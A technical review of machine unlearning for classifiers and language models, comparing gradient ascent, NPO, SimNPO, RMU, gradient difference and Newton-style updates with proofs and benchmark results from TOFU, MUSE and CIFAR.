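Longer answers complicate the choice of b, because r is the product of the ratios for all the tokens. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and each keeps 90% of its original probability. Then r is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. With b at 1, the weight is about 0.01, so the updates for this answer have almost stopped, although the model could probably still give it. With b at 0.1, the weight is 0.74. A value of b that suits short answers may therefore stop the updates too early on long ones.

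The weight is also the same for every token in an answer. In a sentence giving an author's birthplace, perhaps one or two tokens carry the fact and the rest are ordinary English. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, say these irrelevant tokens are one reason simple forget losses often damage general ability. *CALIBURN* (2026) criticises NPO for this lack of control over individual tokens.

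Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves a model away from its original weights much more slowly than ascent does. Their theorem covers logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained by plain gradient descent on forgotten examples that have little in common. The distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Doubling a long NPO run therefore adds a roughly constant distance, although the weights never settle.

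NPO was a clear improvement on TOFU. When Zhang and colleagues tried to make a model forget ten authors, only versions of NPO reached a forget quality above 0.05. With 20 authors, only NPO combined with a retain loss passed that threshold while keeping most of the model's utility. The resulting model's answers about the forgotten authors were fluent but wrong, much as a retrained model's would be.

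### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues object to NPO's use of the original model as a reference. Since every weight starts at about 1, NPO behaves much like ascent during the first pass over the forget set, and they found a large early drop in utility. They also argue that the ratio r is a poor measure of how much forgetting remains. In their test, NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half.

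Their alternative, SimNPO, leaves out the original model and corrects for length. If n is the number of tokens in the answer and P is the current probability of the whole answer, let q = P^(1/n), which is a kind of average probability per token. With its optional margin set to zero, the loss is

L = (2/b) log(1 + q^b),

and the weight on the ascent gradient is

(1/n) · 2q^b / (1 + q^b).

If every token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.9, q is 0.9, as it would be for an answer of any length. With b at 1, the second factor is then 0.95, so it barely reduces the update yet. The factor 1/n gives less weight to long answers, which Fan and colleagues consider easier to forget.

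In a TOFU test of forgetting ten fictitious authors, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO. Their overall utility scores were 0.58 and 0.57, close to the original model's 0.62, because both models still did well on real authors and general facts. But they did much worse on questions about the retained fictitious authors, where word overlap with the true answers was 0.54 for SimNPO and 0.47 for NPO, against 0.97 for the retrained model.

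SimNPO's results on MUSE's news articles were further from those of a retrained model. It removed too much of the articles' wording, scoring 2.3 for reproducing their text, compared with 20.8 for the retrained model. It also left too much of the knowledge, scoring 44.8 for answering questions about the articles, compared with 33.3 for the retrained model. The privacy leakage score, ideally zero, was 72.9 for SimNPO and 108.9 for NPO.

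### Refusals, random labels and scrambled representations

Some methods avoid ascent by training the model to give a different answer. A developer can pair each question in the forget set with "I don't know" and minimise the negative log-probability of that reply. This is ordinary gradient descent on a loss that can't fall below zero, and the gradient shrinks as the model's probability of refusing approaches 1.

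But a retrained model would rarely refuse. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, refusal training kept utility at 0.57, but its forget quality was as low as that of plain ascent. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also tended to answer common-sense questions with "I don't know". The loss also doesn't act directly on the forgotten answer. It makes the model less likely to begin that answer, but once the model has begun it, the probabilities of the later words may not change. As *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) puts it, learning a new response template "does not eliminate the original knowledge".

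Random labels have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues tested them on a small artificial task with two classes, 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. They gave each example in the forget set a random label and trained on the result together with the retain set. This was the only method tested that did not come close to the retrained model's predictions on the forget set within 1,200 steps. Random labels train the model to give both classes equal probability, whereas a retrained model would still make predictions based on what it learned from the retain set. For language models, *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes a comparable method called Mismatch, which uses randomly constructed text.

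Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, to remove hazardous knowledge. As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called its representation. Let h(t) be the representation of token t in the model being trained and h₀(t) its representation in the original model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the loss as

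L = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

Here u is a random direction chosen once at the start, c sets how far along u the target lies, and α is the weight of the retain term. The first term pushes every representation of hazardous text towards this same meaningless target, and the second keeps other representations as they were. Both terms are squared distances, so neither can fall below zero, and the gradient shrinks as a representation approaches its target.

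The value of c must also be chosen. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive version that adjusts c to the size of the forget set's original representations. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, RMU is also highly sensitive to keywords. Once a prompt mentions a hazardous concept, RMU distorts the representations of all later tokens.

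RMU isn't designed to approximate a model retrained without the forgotten data. A model trained without any text about a virus would process a question about it like any other unfamiliar text, whereas RMU turns the model's internal activity on such questions into noise. RMU is therefore a poor fit for requests to remove the influence of particular records.

### Learning rate and stopping time

The result of plain gradient ascent depends heavily on when the developer stops. When Zhang and colleagues tested forgetting two TOFU authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell sharply. They checked the model after every step, which may explain why they found that some older methods passed the 0.05 threshold on this task, whereas Maini and colleagues had found none that did. They report that the best stopping time varied from case to case with no discernible pattern.

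In the logistic regression theorem, the distance that ascent travels depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so doubling either has the same effect. Under NPO, this product appears inside a logarithm, so an error in either setting matters much less. Consistent with this, NPO's forget quality on TOFU levelled off after several passes. The learning rate in these runs decreased steadily after the first pass, which would help any curve level off, but ascent collapsed under the same schedule.

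The theorem may not fully explain the TOFU results, because it assumes plain gradient descent and the experiments used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If NPO's brake shrank every gradient at the same rate, AdamW would largely cancel the effect. The brake can still change the balance between examples, and between the forget and retain losses, which may be how it works in practice.

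NPO also needs tuning, and Zhang and colleagues tuned it using information a developer would not have. They compared methods at the point where each reached its highest forget quality, which they could find only because they had a retrained model. The best weight for the retain loss also changed with the task. When the model had to forget 20 authors, raising this weight from 0 to 2 improved forget quality, but raising it to 5 made it worse. When it had to forget half of the authors, NPO failed at the standard weight and passed at 5, and for 90% of the authors they used a weight of 12.

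### Where the bounded losses come to rest

A forget loss with a lower limit removes the cause of runaway ascent, but reaching that limit doesn't make a model resemble a retrained one. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) proposes the inverted hinge loss as a replacement for ascent. In Garg and colleagues' comparison on Phi-1.5, this loss kept utility at 0.51, down from 0.52, but its forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁷. NPO's forget quality was higher, at 0.00003, but still far below the threshold, so its success on Llama-2 did not carry over to Phi-1.5.

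Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, measured where 14 methods stop. They included gradient difference, RMU, NPO, SimNPO and several newer variants, and applied each to Llama-3 models of three sizes, with 20 TOFU authors to forget. For each answer, they took the position where the model was least certain and calculated the margin,

m = log p(correct token) − log p(most likely other token).

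A negative margin means that the model gives a wrong token a higher probability than the correct one. In the smallest model, which has a billion weights, the retrained reference had an average margin of −4.01, so a wrong token was about 55 times as likely as the correct one. The 14 unlearned models had margins between −2.33 and −0.14, so the wrong token was only about 1.2 to 10 times as likely. Across all three sizes, 41 of the 42 unlearned models had higher margins than the retrained reference, so the forgotten answers were still more likely, relative to wrong ones, than they would be in a retrained model. All 14 methods also failed TOFU's forget quality test in the smallest model, where the best p-value was about 0.001.

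The one exception was gradient difference on the largest model, which has eight billion weights. The margin was −5.42, compared with −4.93 for the reference, but the model had lost most of its ability to answer questions about real authors and world facts. Yin and colleagues treat this as destruction of the model rather than successful forgetting.

Plain ascent, tested separately, had a utility of 0.000. In a step-by-step recording, the loss on the retain set reached the hundreds within about ten steps. The recording started from a model that had already undergone another unlearning method, so it doesn't show how quickly an untouched model would collapse.

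Yin and colleagues explain the clustering above the reference as a balance between the two losses. Under NPO, the gradient that lowers a forgotten token's probability weakens as that probability falls. The retain loss raises the probability, because the forgotten and retained answers share wording, and eventually even its weak effect is enough to prevent a further fall. More training with the same losses would then make no difference. The forgetting gradient in gradient difference does not weaken this way, so whether the probability stops falling depends on the strength of the retain loss.

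Their theorem assumes that the retain loss keeps the forgotten tokens' probabilities above some level, but they do not explain what would ensure this for gradient difference and RMU. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem, although they cover only one position in each answer, and that position can differ between the unlearned model and the reference.

To get past this resting point, Yin and colleagues add a loss called Margin Calibration. Its push depends on how far the margin is above the retrained model's, and does not fade just because the token's probability is low. The added loss made forgotten answers harder to recover through further training, which was its main purpose, but it did not bring the models close to retrained ones. In the smallest model, the average margin ended up about 31 below the reference, because the loss doesn't raise a margin that has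 fallen too far. Average utility dropped from 0.27 to 0.11. Only two of the 14 models then passed the forget quality test, even though this version of the method had used the retrained model's margins as its target.

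## Why forgetting one set of data disturbs the rest

Updates from the forget loss and the retain loss change the same weights. If the forget and retain sets have something in common, an update that makes the model worse on the forget set is likely to make it worse on the retain set too. *Ascent Fails to Forget* argues that this dependence between the sets is a central reason gradient ascent fails, with or without descent on the retain set.

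### Randomly chosen forget sets

The argument begins with the case in which the forget set is a random sample of the training data:

1. A retrained model has never seen the forget set.
2. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, the forgotten examples are just more test examples for the retrained model.
3. The retrained model should therefore be about as accurate on the forget set as on the test data.
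4. A method that pushes accuracy on the forget set far below that level moves the model away from the retrained one.

Step 3 allows for some sampling error. If the forget set has n examples, the probability that the two accuracies differ by e or more is at most

2 exp(−2ne²).

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of n independent results differs from its expected value by e or more. With n = 1,000 and e = 0.05, that probability is at most 2 exp(−5), or about 1.3%. So if a retrained model classifies 90% of test images correctly, it will almost certainly classify between 85% and 95% of the forgotten images correctly. The original model may get nearly all of them right because it trained on them. Unlearning should then lower accuracy on these images by about ten percentage points, but gradient ascent keeps pushing it towards zero.

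The bound is much weaker for small forget sets. With 500 examples, the probability of a five-point gap is at most about 16%. With 100, the bound is above 100%, so it is uninformative. One person's deletion request may well cover fewer than 100 examples, and they are unlikely to be a random sample.

*Ascent Fails to Forget* also concludes that lowering accuracy on a random forget set inevitably harms test accuracy, but its proof doesn't establish this. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the retrained model because its weights don't depend on the forgotten examples. An unlearned model's weights do depend on them, and a large network could in principle learn wrong answers to those examples alone. Such a network would match the retrained model poorly but might keep its test accuracy. The damage to the rest of the model therefore depends on what the forgotten examples share with other data.

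### Overlap in logistic regression

Logistic regression is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of this overlap exactly. The model multiplies each number in the input, or coordinate, by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a class from the sign of the total. Suppose one coordinate has weight w, and some examples are non-zero only on this coordinate, where their value equals their label, +1 or −1. Any positive w then classifies these examples correctly.

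Let r be the share of the retain set that lies on this coordinate. *Ascent Fails to Forget* uses the exponential loss, a close relative of the usual logistic loss, so the part of the retraining loss that involves w is

r·e^(−w) + (λ/2)·w²,

where λ is a penalty on large weights. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so λw = r·e^(−w), which rearranges to w·e^w = r/λ. The Lambert W function is defined as the solution to this kind of equation: if w·e^w = z, then w = W(z). Let d and f be the shares of the whole training set and of the forget set that lie on the coordinate. Gradient difference subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set, so r − f takes the place of r. The three solutions are

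original model: w = W(d/λ)

retrained model: w = W(r/λ)

gradient difference: w = W((r − f)/λ).

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 100 to forget. All 100 lie on the coordinate, as do 450 of the 900 retained examples, and the penalty is 2, so d is 0.55, r is 0.5 and f is 1. The weight is W(0.275) = 0.221 in the original model and W(0.25) = 0.204 in the retrained one, but gradient difference settles at W(−0.25) = −0.357. It moves the weight in the same direction as retraining but about 35 times as far. Since the weight is now negative, the model misclassifies all 450 retained examples on the coordinate.

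The outcome changes with the number of forgotten examples that lie on the coordinate:

| Forgotten examples on the coordinate | Original weight | Retrained weight | Weight after gradient difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.221 | 0.204 | −0.357 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0 |
| 30 of 100 | 0.197 | 0.204 | 0.091 |

The middle row resembles a random forget set because half of each set lies on the coordinate. Retraining leaves the weight unchanged, but gradient difference erases it completely. In the bottom row, retraining raises the weight slightly because the coordinate is more common in the retain set than in the full data. Gradient difference lowers the weight, so each step moves it further from its retrained value, and the best choice is to take no steps. *Ascent Fails to Forget* proves that this happens for a range of forget sets in which the coordinate is less common than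 in the retain set. In the top row, the weight passes through its retrained value on the way down, but a developer would need to know that value to stop there.

A penalty of 2 is also unusually large. The Lambert W function has no real value below −1/e (about −0.37). With a penalty of 1, the top row would require W(−0.5), so gradient difference would have no resting point and the weight would fall without limit.

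In this problem, descent on the retain set alone would eventually reach the retrained weight, because it minimises the same loss as retraining. Any ascent term left in the loss shifts the minimum away from that weight. In neural networks, however, descent alone may hardly change the model, because a network that already fits its retain set gets very little gradient from it.

A network's loss can also have several minima, in which case later training on the retain set may not repair the damage. *Ascent Fails to Forget* constructs an example with 14 points: five negatives at −1, four positives at 1, one negative at 3 and four positives at 4. The best available classifier gets every point right except the negative at 3. If a developer forgets two of the positives at 4 by retraining, the classifier barely changes and gets 11 of the remaining 12 points right. If the developer uses gradient difference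 instead, the two forgotten points cancel out the two retained ones at 4, so none of them affects the loss. The classifier at the new minimum gets the negative at 3 right but both retained positives at 4 wrong, so it gets only 10 of the 12 right. This minimum is near a local minimum of the ordinary loss, so more descent on the retain set can leave the model stuck there.

### Runs that barely move and runs that break the model

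These examples use very simple models, and the proofs do not cover deep networks. *Ascent Fails to Forget* therefore also tests ascent on ResNet-9 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. It uses Georgiev and colleagues' nine forget sets and their KLoM score, which is zero for a perfect match with retraining. Three of the sets are random samples of 10, 100 and 500 images. The other six contain images that share a strong pattern of influence on the model's predictions.

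The experiments tested 35 combinations of learning rate and duration for plain ascent, and 48 combinations of settings for a version that follows ascent with descent on the retain set, using 100 models for each combination. The paper reports all the results, whereas earlier work often reported only the best.

Most runs either barely changed the models or broke them. On images with the strongest shared influence, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On random images, some runs of plain ascent brought results on the forget set closer to those of retraining but badly damaged the models. The clearest success was on a set of images that shared a weaker pattern of influence, where some runs that combined ascent and descent improved the forget-set score without breaking the models. To forget 0.2% of the data, these runs used about 25% as much computation as full retraining.

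Plain ascent also seemed to work on the set of ten random images with the right learning rate and stopping time, but the experimenters could identify those settings only by comparing the results with 100 retrained models. If the forget set is small enough and enough combinations of settings are tried, one combination may look successful by chance. *Ascent Fails to Forget* calls this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion".

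An easy dataset can also make an unlearning method look better than it is. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, many images are near-duplicates. Models trained with and without 10% of the images had a 95th-percentile KLoM of only 1.79 on the forget set, about the same as on the other data, so a method that did nothing would get a good score. The paper recommends measuring the gap between the original and retrained models before testing any unlearning method.

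The contrast between random images and those with shared influence fits the claim that overlap between the sets causes the failures, but this evidence is indirect because the experiments did not measure the overlap. *Ascent Fails to Forget* proposes measuring it with influence functions, and does not establish which kinds of correlation are most harmful.

### When ascent and descent cancel out

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) propose a reason why some unlearning runs barely change the model. They study a model at a minimum of its training loss and assume it fits every example so well that each example's gradient is zero there. Under this assumption, the gradient near the minimum depends only on how far the weights have moved from it and on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

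The loss on each example curves strongly in its own set of directions. If these directions are similar for the retained and forgotten examples, descent on the retained examples pulls the weights back along the same directions in which ascent on the forgotten ones pushes them out, and the two largely cancel. If the directions differ, descent does little to oppose ascent. Chang and Khanna use the term "coherence" for the degree of similarity. Their measure, σ, covers similarity within each set as well as between the two.

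Training on small random batches adds noise, which can also shake the weights out of the minimum. Chang and Khanna prove that they will escape if the curvature is large enough compared with the coherence. When both sets have n examples, the condition simplifies to

s ≥ √2·σ / (η·n·√(n/B − 1)),

where s is the strongest curvature of a weighted average of the two losses, η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Greater coherence raises the threshold, and a higher learning rate lowers it. With 50 examples in each set, increasing the batch size from 5 to 25 makes the threshold three times as high. If each batch contains all 50 examples, there is no noise and the condition can never be met. In simulations with artificial curvature matrices, the boundary between runs that stayed and runs that escaped closely followed the predictions.

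Chang and Khanna's theory also predicts that memorised examples are easier to forget. If a model has learned a pattern common to all its data, the examples have similar curvature and hold the weights in place. If it has memorised random details of each example, their curvature directions have little in common. To test this, Chang and Khanna trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with different amounts of random noise, then tried to unlearn 10% of the training set. After 400 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 1.4 with the least noise, 2.4 with a medium amount and 5.5 with the most, although results varied widely between runs.

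However, they count leaving the old minimum as success, whether or not the model ends up near a retrained one. A model that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. A loss of 5.5 means the model gives the correct labels much less probability than guessing would, which a retrained model is unlikely to do. The theory is therefore better evidence about when ascent can move a model out of its old minimum than about when it achieves unlearning.

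It does help explain why gradient difference can fail in two opposite ways on overlapping data. If the retain loss is strong enough, it holds the model near its starting point. If the ascent term is stronger along the directions the forget and retain sets share, as in the top row of the logistic example, it pushes the model far past the retrained one.

### Damage near the forget set and far from it

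Overlap also affects which examples suffer the most damage. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work this out for linear regression when ascent removes a single example x_f. They compare the error on a retained example x_q with its error under a retrained model. Apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, the expected excess error is

(x_q · x_f)² × c,

where c depends on the ascent settings, the forgotten example and the noise in the data, but not on x_q. The product x_q · x_f measures how much the two examples overlap. If all examples have the same length, one with an overlap of 0.9 suffers 81 times as much excess error as one with an overlap of 0.1. An average over the whole retain set can therefore look healthy while a few close neighbours of the forgotten example do badly.

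Dolgova and Stich found the same pattern in MNIST classifiers after unlearning every image of the digit 9. Accuracy fell further below that of a retrained model on digits whose internal representations were closer to those of 9. MNIST's near-duplicate images make it a poor test for random forget sets, but they matter less here because removing a whole class greatly changes the retrained model.

Further training on the retain set only partly solves the problem. Dolgova and Stich analyse random labelling combined with training on the full retain set. In their simplified model, the unlearned model's predictions on the retained examples eventually match the retrained model's. But the random labels still determine what the unlearned model does in the directions that only the forget set covers. Its predictions can therefore differ from the retrained model's on new examples that partly resemble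 the forgotten ones, and a test on the retain set would miss this error.

They therefore replace the random labels with estimates of what a retrained model would predict. They train a small network on the retained images most similar to the forget set and use its predictions as targets for the forgotten images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, this brought the unlearned model substantially closer to a retrained one, especially on images similar to the forgotten ones. The method also addresses the missing targets problem, and it requires much less computation than Georgiev and colleagues' method.

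Other work tries to protect similar retained examples directly. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) looks for units in the network that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set, and reports less damage to similar retained examples in eleven experimental settings. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) first unlearns the forget set while protecting less related retained data, then repairs performance on the retained examples most closely related to the forget set. Both methods need access to the retained data.

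In language models, the damage also reaches unrelated material. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and created 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used plain gradient ascent, NPO (whose updates shrink as forgetting proceeds) and UNDIAL (which trains a model to match an adjusted version of its own outputs). They then measured perplexity on the forgotten passages, other passages on the same topic and passages on other topics. Perplexity rises as a model gives less probability to the actual words of a text.

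In Llama, gradient ascent multiplied average perplexity by 5.20 on the forgotten passages, 3.80 on text about the same topic and 2.42 on text about other topics. The order was the same for every combination of model and method. Su and colleagues also define a ratio of the logarithm of the damage to the logarithm of the intended forgetting. For these averages, the ratio is about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics, so on this logarithmic scale the damage to other topics was more than half as large as the intended forgetting. They had no model retrained without the 50 forgotten passages for comparison, but leaving so few passages out of a huge training set would probably have very little effect on a model's knowledge of other topics.

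Ascent had its largest effect on Qwen, where perplexity on the forget set rose to 12.85 times its original value. Under NPO and UNDIAL, it rose to between 1.05 and 1.65 times the original across the two models. These gentler methods therefore also caused much less forgetting, and the experiment does not show how much damage they would do if run until they caused as much forgetting as ascent.

A model's perplexity on a passage can rise without the model losing the facts in it. Su and colleagues also gave Llama multiple-choice questions about the passages before and after ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten passages (from 61% to 52%), 3.6 on passages on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics, the same order as for perplexity. Perplexity on the forgotten passages had risen about fivefold, so ascent had disrupted the model's ability to predict their wording far more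 than its ability to recognise the answers.

Before unlearning, Su and colleagues could partly predict the damage from the texts alone. The most useful predictor was the distance between the average position of the forget set and that of the other passages in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are close together. On a topic left out of their training, the best of three statistical models explained 58% to 89% of the variation in damage, depending on the language model and unlearning method. Such predictions could help a developer decide what to check after unlearning, or which retained data to include. Su and colleagues tested only three unlearning methods and two language models of similar size.

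### Conditions under which ascent provably works

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that a single ascent step can succeed if the training examples barely overlap. Their proof relies on what happens when someone trains certain simple models for a very long time. The weights tend towards a solution that separates the two classes by a wide margin relative to the size of the weights. For a linear model, this solution is a sum with one term for each training example:

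w = a₁y₁x₁ + a₂y₂x₂ + … + a_m y_m x_m,

where xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1, and aᵢ is a coefficient that is never negative. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of its yᵢxᵢ from the weights. If the step has the right size, it removes exactly that example's term and leaves the others. And if the examples are nearly at right angles to each other, removing one term hardly changes the model's output for the rest, so the remaining sum is close to what retraining would produce.

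The proof for networks with one hidden layer is harder because a small change in the weights can switch some units on or off for other examples. Melamed and colleagues show that this effect stays small when the data are nearly orthogonal. They extend the result to several forgotten examples, each with its own step size, and describe an artificial dataset on which the model stays accurate on new data.

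The theorem requires almost no overlap between training examples. In a network with n hidden units and m training examples, each of length about one, no two examples may overlap by more than 0.01/(4mn). With 1,000 examples and 100 units, the limit is 0.000000025. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so random data would need around 10¹⁵ dimensions to meet this limit, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The condition may be stricter than necessary, because Melamed and colleagues' experiment used ten random points in 1,000 dimensions, which overlap more than the theorem allows. Even there, the result got worse when the step size was far from the predicted value.

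The criterion for success is also weaker for networks than for linear models. A linear model has only one widest-margin solution, so an unlearned model close to that solution is also close to the retrained model. A network can have several solutions that satisfy the corresponding conditions, so although Melamed and colleagues prove that the unlearned network is close to one of them, retraining might lead to another. They describe their criterion as a necessary condition for successful unlearning.

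Their theorem is compatible with *Ascent Fails to Forget*. It assumes data without the overlap that causes the failures in that paper, and it covers a single step of known size, so the updates cannot diverge. In Dolgova and Stich's formula, a retained example is also undamaged if it has no overlap with the forgotten one. These results support ascent for isolated examples if the developer can work out the right step size, but they offer little support for repeated ascent on natural images or text, where examples have a lot in common.

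### When the retrained model has something new

Even a method that removed the forgotten examples' contribution without harming anything else might not match retraining. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that deleting a tiny part of the data can cause a retrained model to learn a feature (a pattern in the data that the model represents internally) that the original never had.

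In their construction, each input contains a shortcut, a number whose sign always matches the label, and two other numbers. The sign of those two numbers' product matches the label in the retain set but is always the opposite in the forget set. The two numbers are larger in the forget set, so the two sets' contributions cancel out exactly, however small the forget set is. A model trained on all the data therefore relies on the shortcut and doesn't use the product. Without the forget set, the product becomes useful, and a retrained model relies on it so heavily that the shortcut is negligible in comparison. To match the retrained model, an unlearning method would have to make the original model use the product, which it never learned to do.

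Training on random labels for the forget set does not achieve this, even when combined with ordinary training on the retain set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up about 50 times as strong as the product feature. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained model's balance between the two features. But if the shortcut is strong enough, or the initial weights small enough, ascent takes nearly as long as retraining from scratch.

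Dolgova and colleagues also tested eight unlearning methods on ViT-Tiny, a small image model, after deleting 20% of CIFAR-100. The deleted images came from 20 classes, one in each of the dataset's 20 groups of related classes. Most methods did well on the usual unlearning scores, but none came close to reproducing the retrained models' features for the forgotten images. Some kept most of the original features, while others lost them without gaining those of the retrained models.

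The researchers tested whether this mattered by freezing each model's internal layers and training a new final layer to recognise 102 kinds of flower. The retrained models reached 90.3% accuracy, slightly above the original's 89.7%. A version of gradient difference called NegGrad+ reached 84.4%, and random labels only 75.5%. Both methods had therefore damaged general visual features that retraining would have kept. A method based on influence functions scored 89.7%, but its features were almost the same as the original's, including those that made the forgotten images easy to relearn.

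These comparisons could reflect some other difference between the methods, so Dolgova and colleagues changed the features directly. They took models unlearned with SalUn, which restricts unlearning to the weights that respond most strongly to the forget set, and added features that the retrained models had but the unlearned ones lacked. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not. The repair requires the retrained models' features, so it helps to identify the cause of the damage but does not let developers avoid retraining.

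## Curvature-based updates and the limits of guarantees

Gradient ascent gives the direction in which to move the weights, but not how far to move them. Curvature-based methods estimate both and try to reach the retrained weights in a single step. One example is the influence-function method that left a model's features almost unchanged in Dolgova and colleagues' comparison. For simple models, researchers can prove how close the step comes to the retrained weights, and adding noise can turn that proof into a formal guarantee of unlearning.

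### One step to the retrained weights

Let θ* be the weights that minimise the loss on all the training data, and θ_r the weights that minimise the loss on the retain set. Here L_r and L_f are sums over the retained and forgotten examples, not averages. The gradient is zero at a minimum, which gives two equations:

∇L_r(θ*) + ∇L_f(θ*) = 0 and ∇L_r(θ_r) = 0.

The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of L_r at θ*. It has an entry for every pair of weights, which gives how quickly the gradient for one weight changes as the other moves. If the curvature is roughly constant between θ* and θ_r, then

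∇L_r(θ_r) ≈ ∇L_r(θ*) + H(θ_r − θ*).

The left side is zero, and the first equation lets us replace ∇L_r(θ*) with −∇L_f(θ*). Rearranging gives the Newton update:

θ_r ≈ θ* + H⁻¹∇L_f(θ*).

This update is a gradient ascent step on the forget set, with the inverse Hessian in place of the learning rate. The step is short in directions where the loss on the retained examples curves strongly, and long where that loss is nearly flat.

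Suppose a model is a single number θ, and its loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². With training data 1, 2, 3 and 10, the best θ is the mean, 4. To remove the 10, we need its gradient, 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature of the retained loss, which is 3 because each retained example contributes 1. The update divides the gradient by the curvature and adds the result to θ, which gives 4 − 6/3 = 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues point out in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) that the update is exact for least-squares regression in general, because a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere.

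The influence function gives almost the same formula. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GIF*, derive it by changing the weight of the forgotten examples in the loss by a tiny amount and extrapolating to complete removal. They ignore how removing these examples changes the curvature, reasoning that the examples are a tiny part of the data. The formula therefore uses the Hessian for all the data, which is 4 in the example above, and gives 4 − 6/4 = 2.5, only three quarters of the way to the retrained value. The update would cover 99.9% of the distance if one example in a thousand were removed, but only half if half the data were removed.

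### What goes wrong in deep networks

If the loss isn't quadratic, the Newton update has an error even for a small removal. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, give the bound

error ≤ (M/2) · ‖H⁻¹‖ · ‖θ* − θ_r‖²,

where M limits how quickly the curvature can change and ‖H⁻¹‖ is large if the loss is nearly flat in some direction. Doubling the distance between the original and retrained weights quadruples the bound, so the method suits small forget sets. Guo and colleagues prove something similar for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Their bound on the leftover gradient grows roughly with the square of the number of examples removed in one batch, but only in proportion to that number if the developer removes them one at a time and recomputes the Hessian.

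The derivation also assumes a convex loss, shaped like a bowl, so that retraining always leads to the same minimum. A deep network's loss has many minima, and retraining with a new seed may reach a distant one that cannot be found from the curvature at θ*. Where the loss curves downwards, the formula can even move the parameters towards a maximum, because it solves only for a point with zero gradient.

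Developers also don't usually train a network all the way to a minimum. They often stop early because this gives better results on new data. The gradient over all the data is then not zero, so the gradient on the forgotten examples no longer determines the gradient on the retained examples. A developer can compute the retained gradient directly, but the update then combines unlearning with further training that a retrained model would not have had if it were also stopped early.

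Finally, the Hessian must have an inverse, which requires some curvature in every direction. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured the Hessian of a small image classifier and found that the curvature was zero in many directions and close to zero in many others. The number of flat directions grew during training. If the gradient in some direction is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.001, the Newton step there has length 10, which is likely to wreck the model.

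The two standard remedies are a pseudoinverse and damping. A pseudoinverse ignores directions with exactly zero curvature, but nearly flat directions still produce huge steps. Damping adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. A constant of 0.1 would reduce the step of 10 to about 0.1, but it would also halve the step in a direction with curvature 0.1, where the original estimate may have been sound. Bui and colleagues found that both remedies could destroy a model's performance without careful tuning.

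### The Hessian of a billion-parameter model

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes each, the entries would fill four million terabytes, whereas the weights fill four gigabytes. Inverting the matrix by standard methods would take around 10²⁷ operations, or about 30,000 years on a processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal entries, one for each weight. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) warns that this discards all information about how weights interact, which may lead to poor unlearning in deep networks because different examples share the same internal features.

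Another approach avoids storing the matrix. A program can multiply the Hessian by a vector for about the price of computing a gradient, and repeated multiplications can approximate the inverse. For a single curvature h between 0 and 1, the underlying series is

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

Getting within 1% of the answer takes seven terms when h is 0.5 and about 4,600 when h is 0.001. If h is negative, the series diverges. Nearly flat directions are therefore a problem here too, and damping is again the usual remedy. Zhang and colleagues found this approach 470 times faster than computing the exact inverse for a small digit classifier. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) reports updating a network with 3.3 million weights in under 30 seconds, but acknowledges that the approximation weakens the theoretical guarantees.

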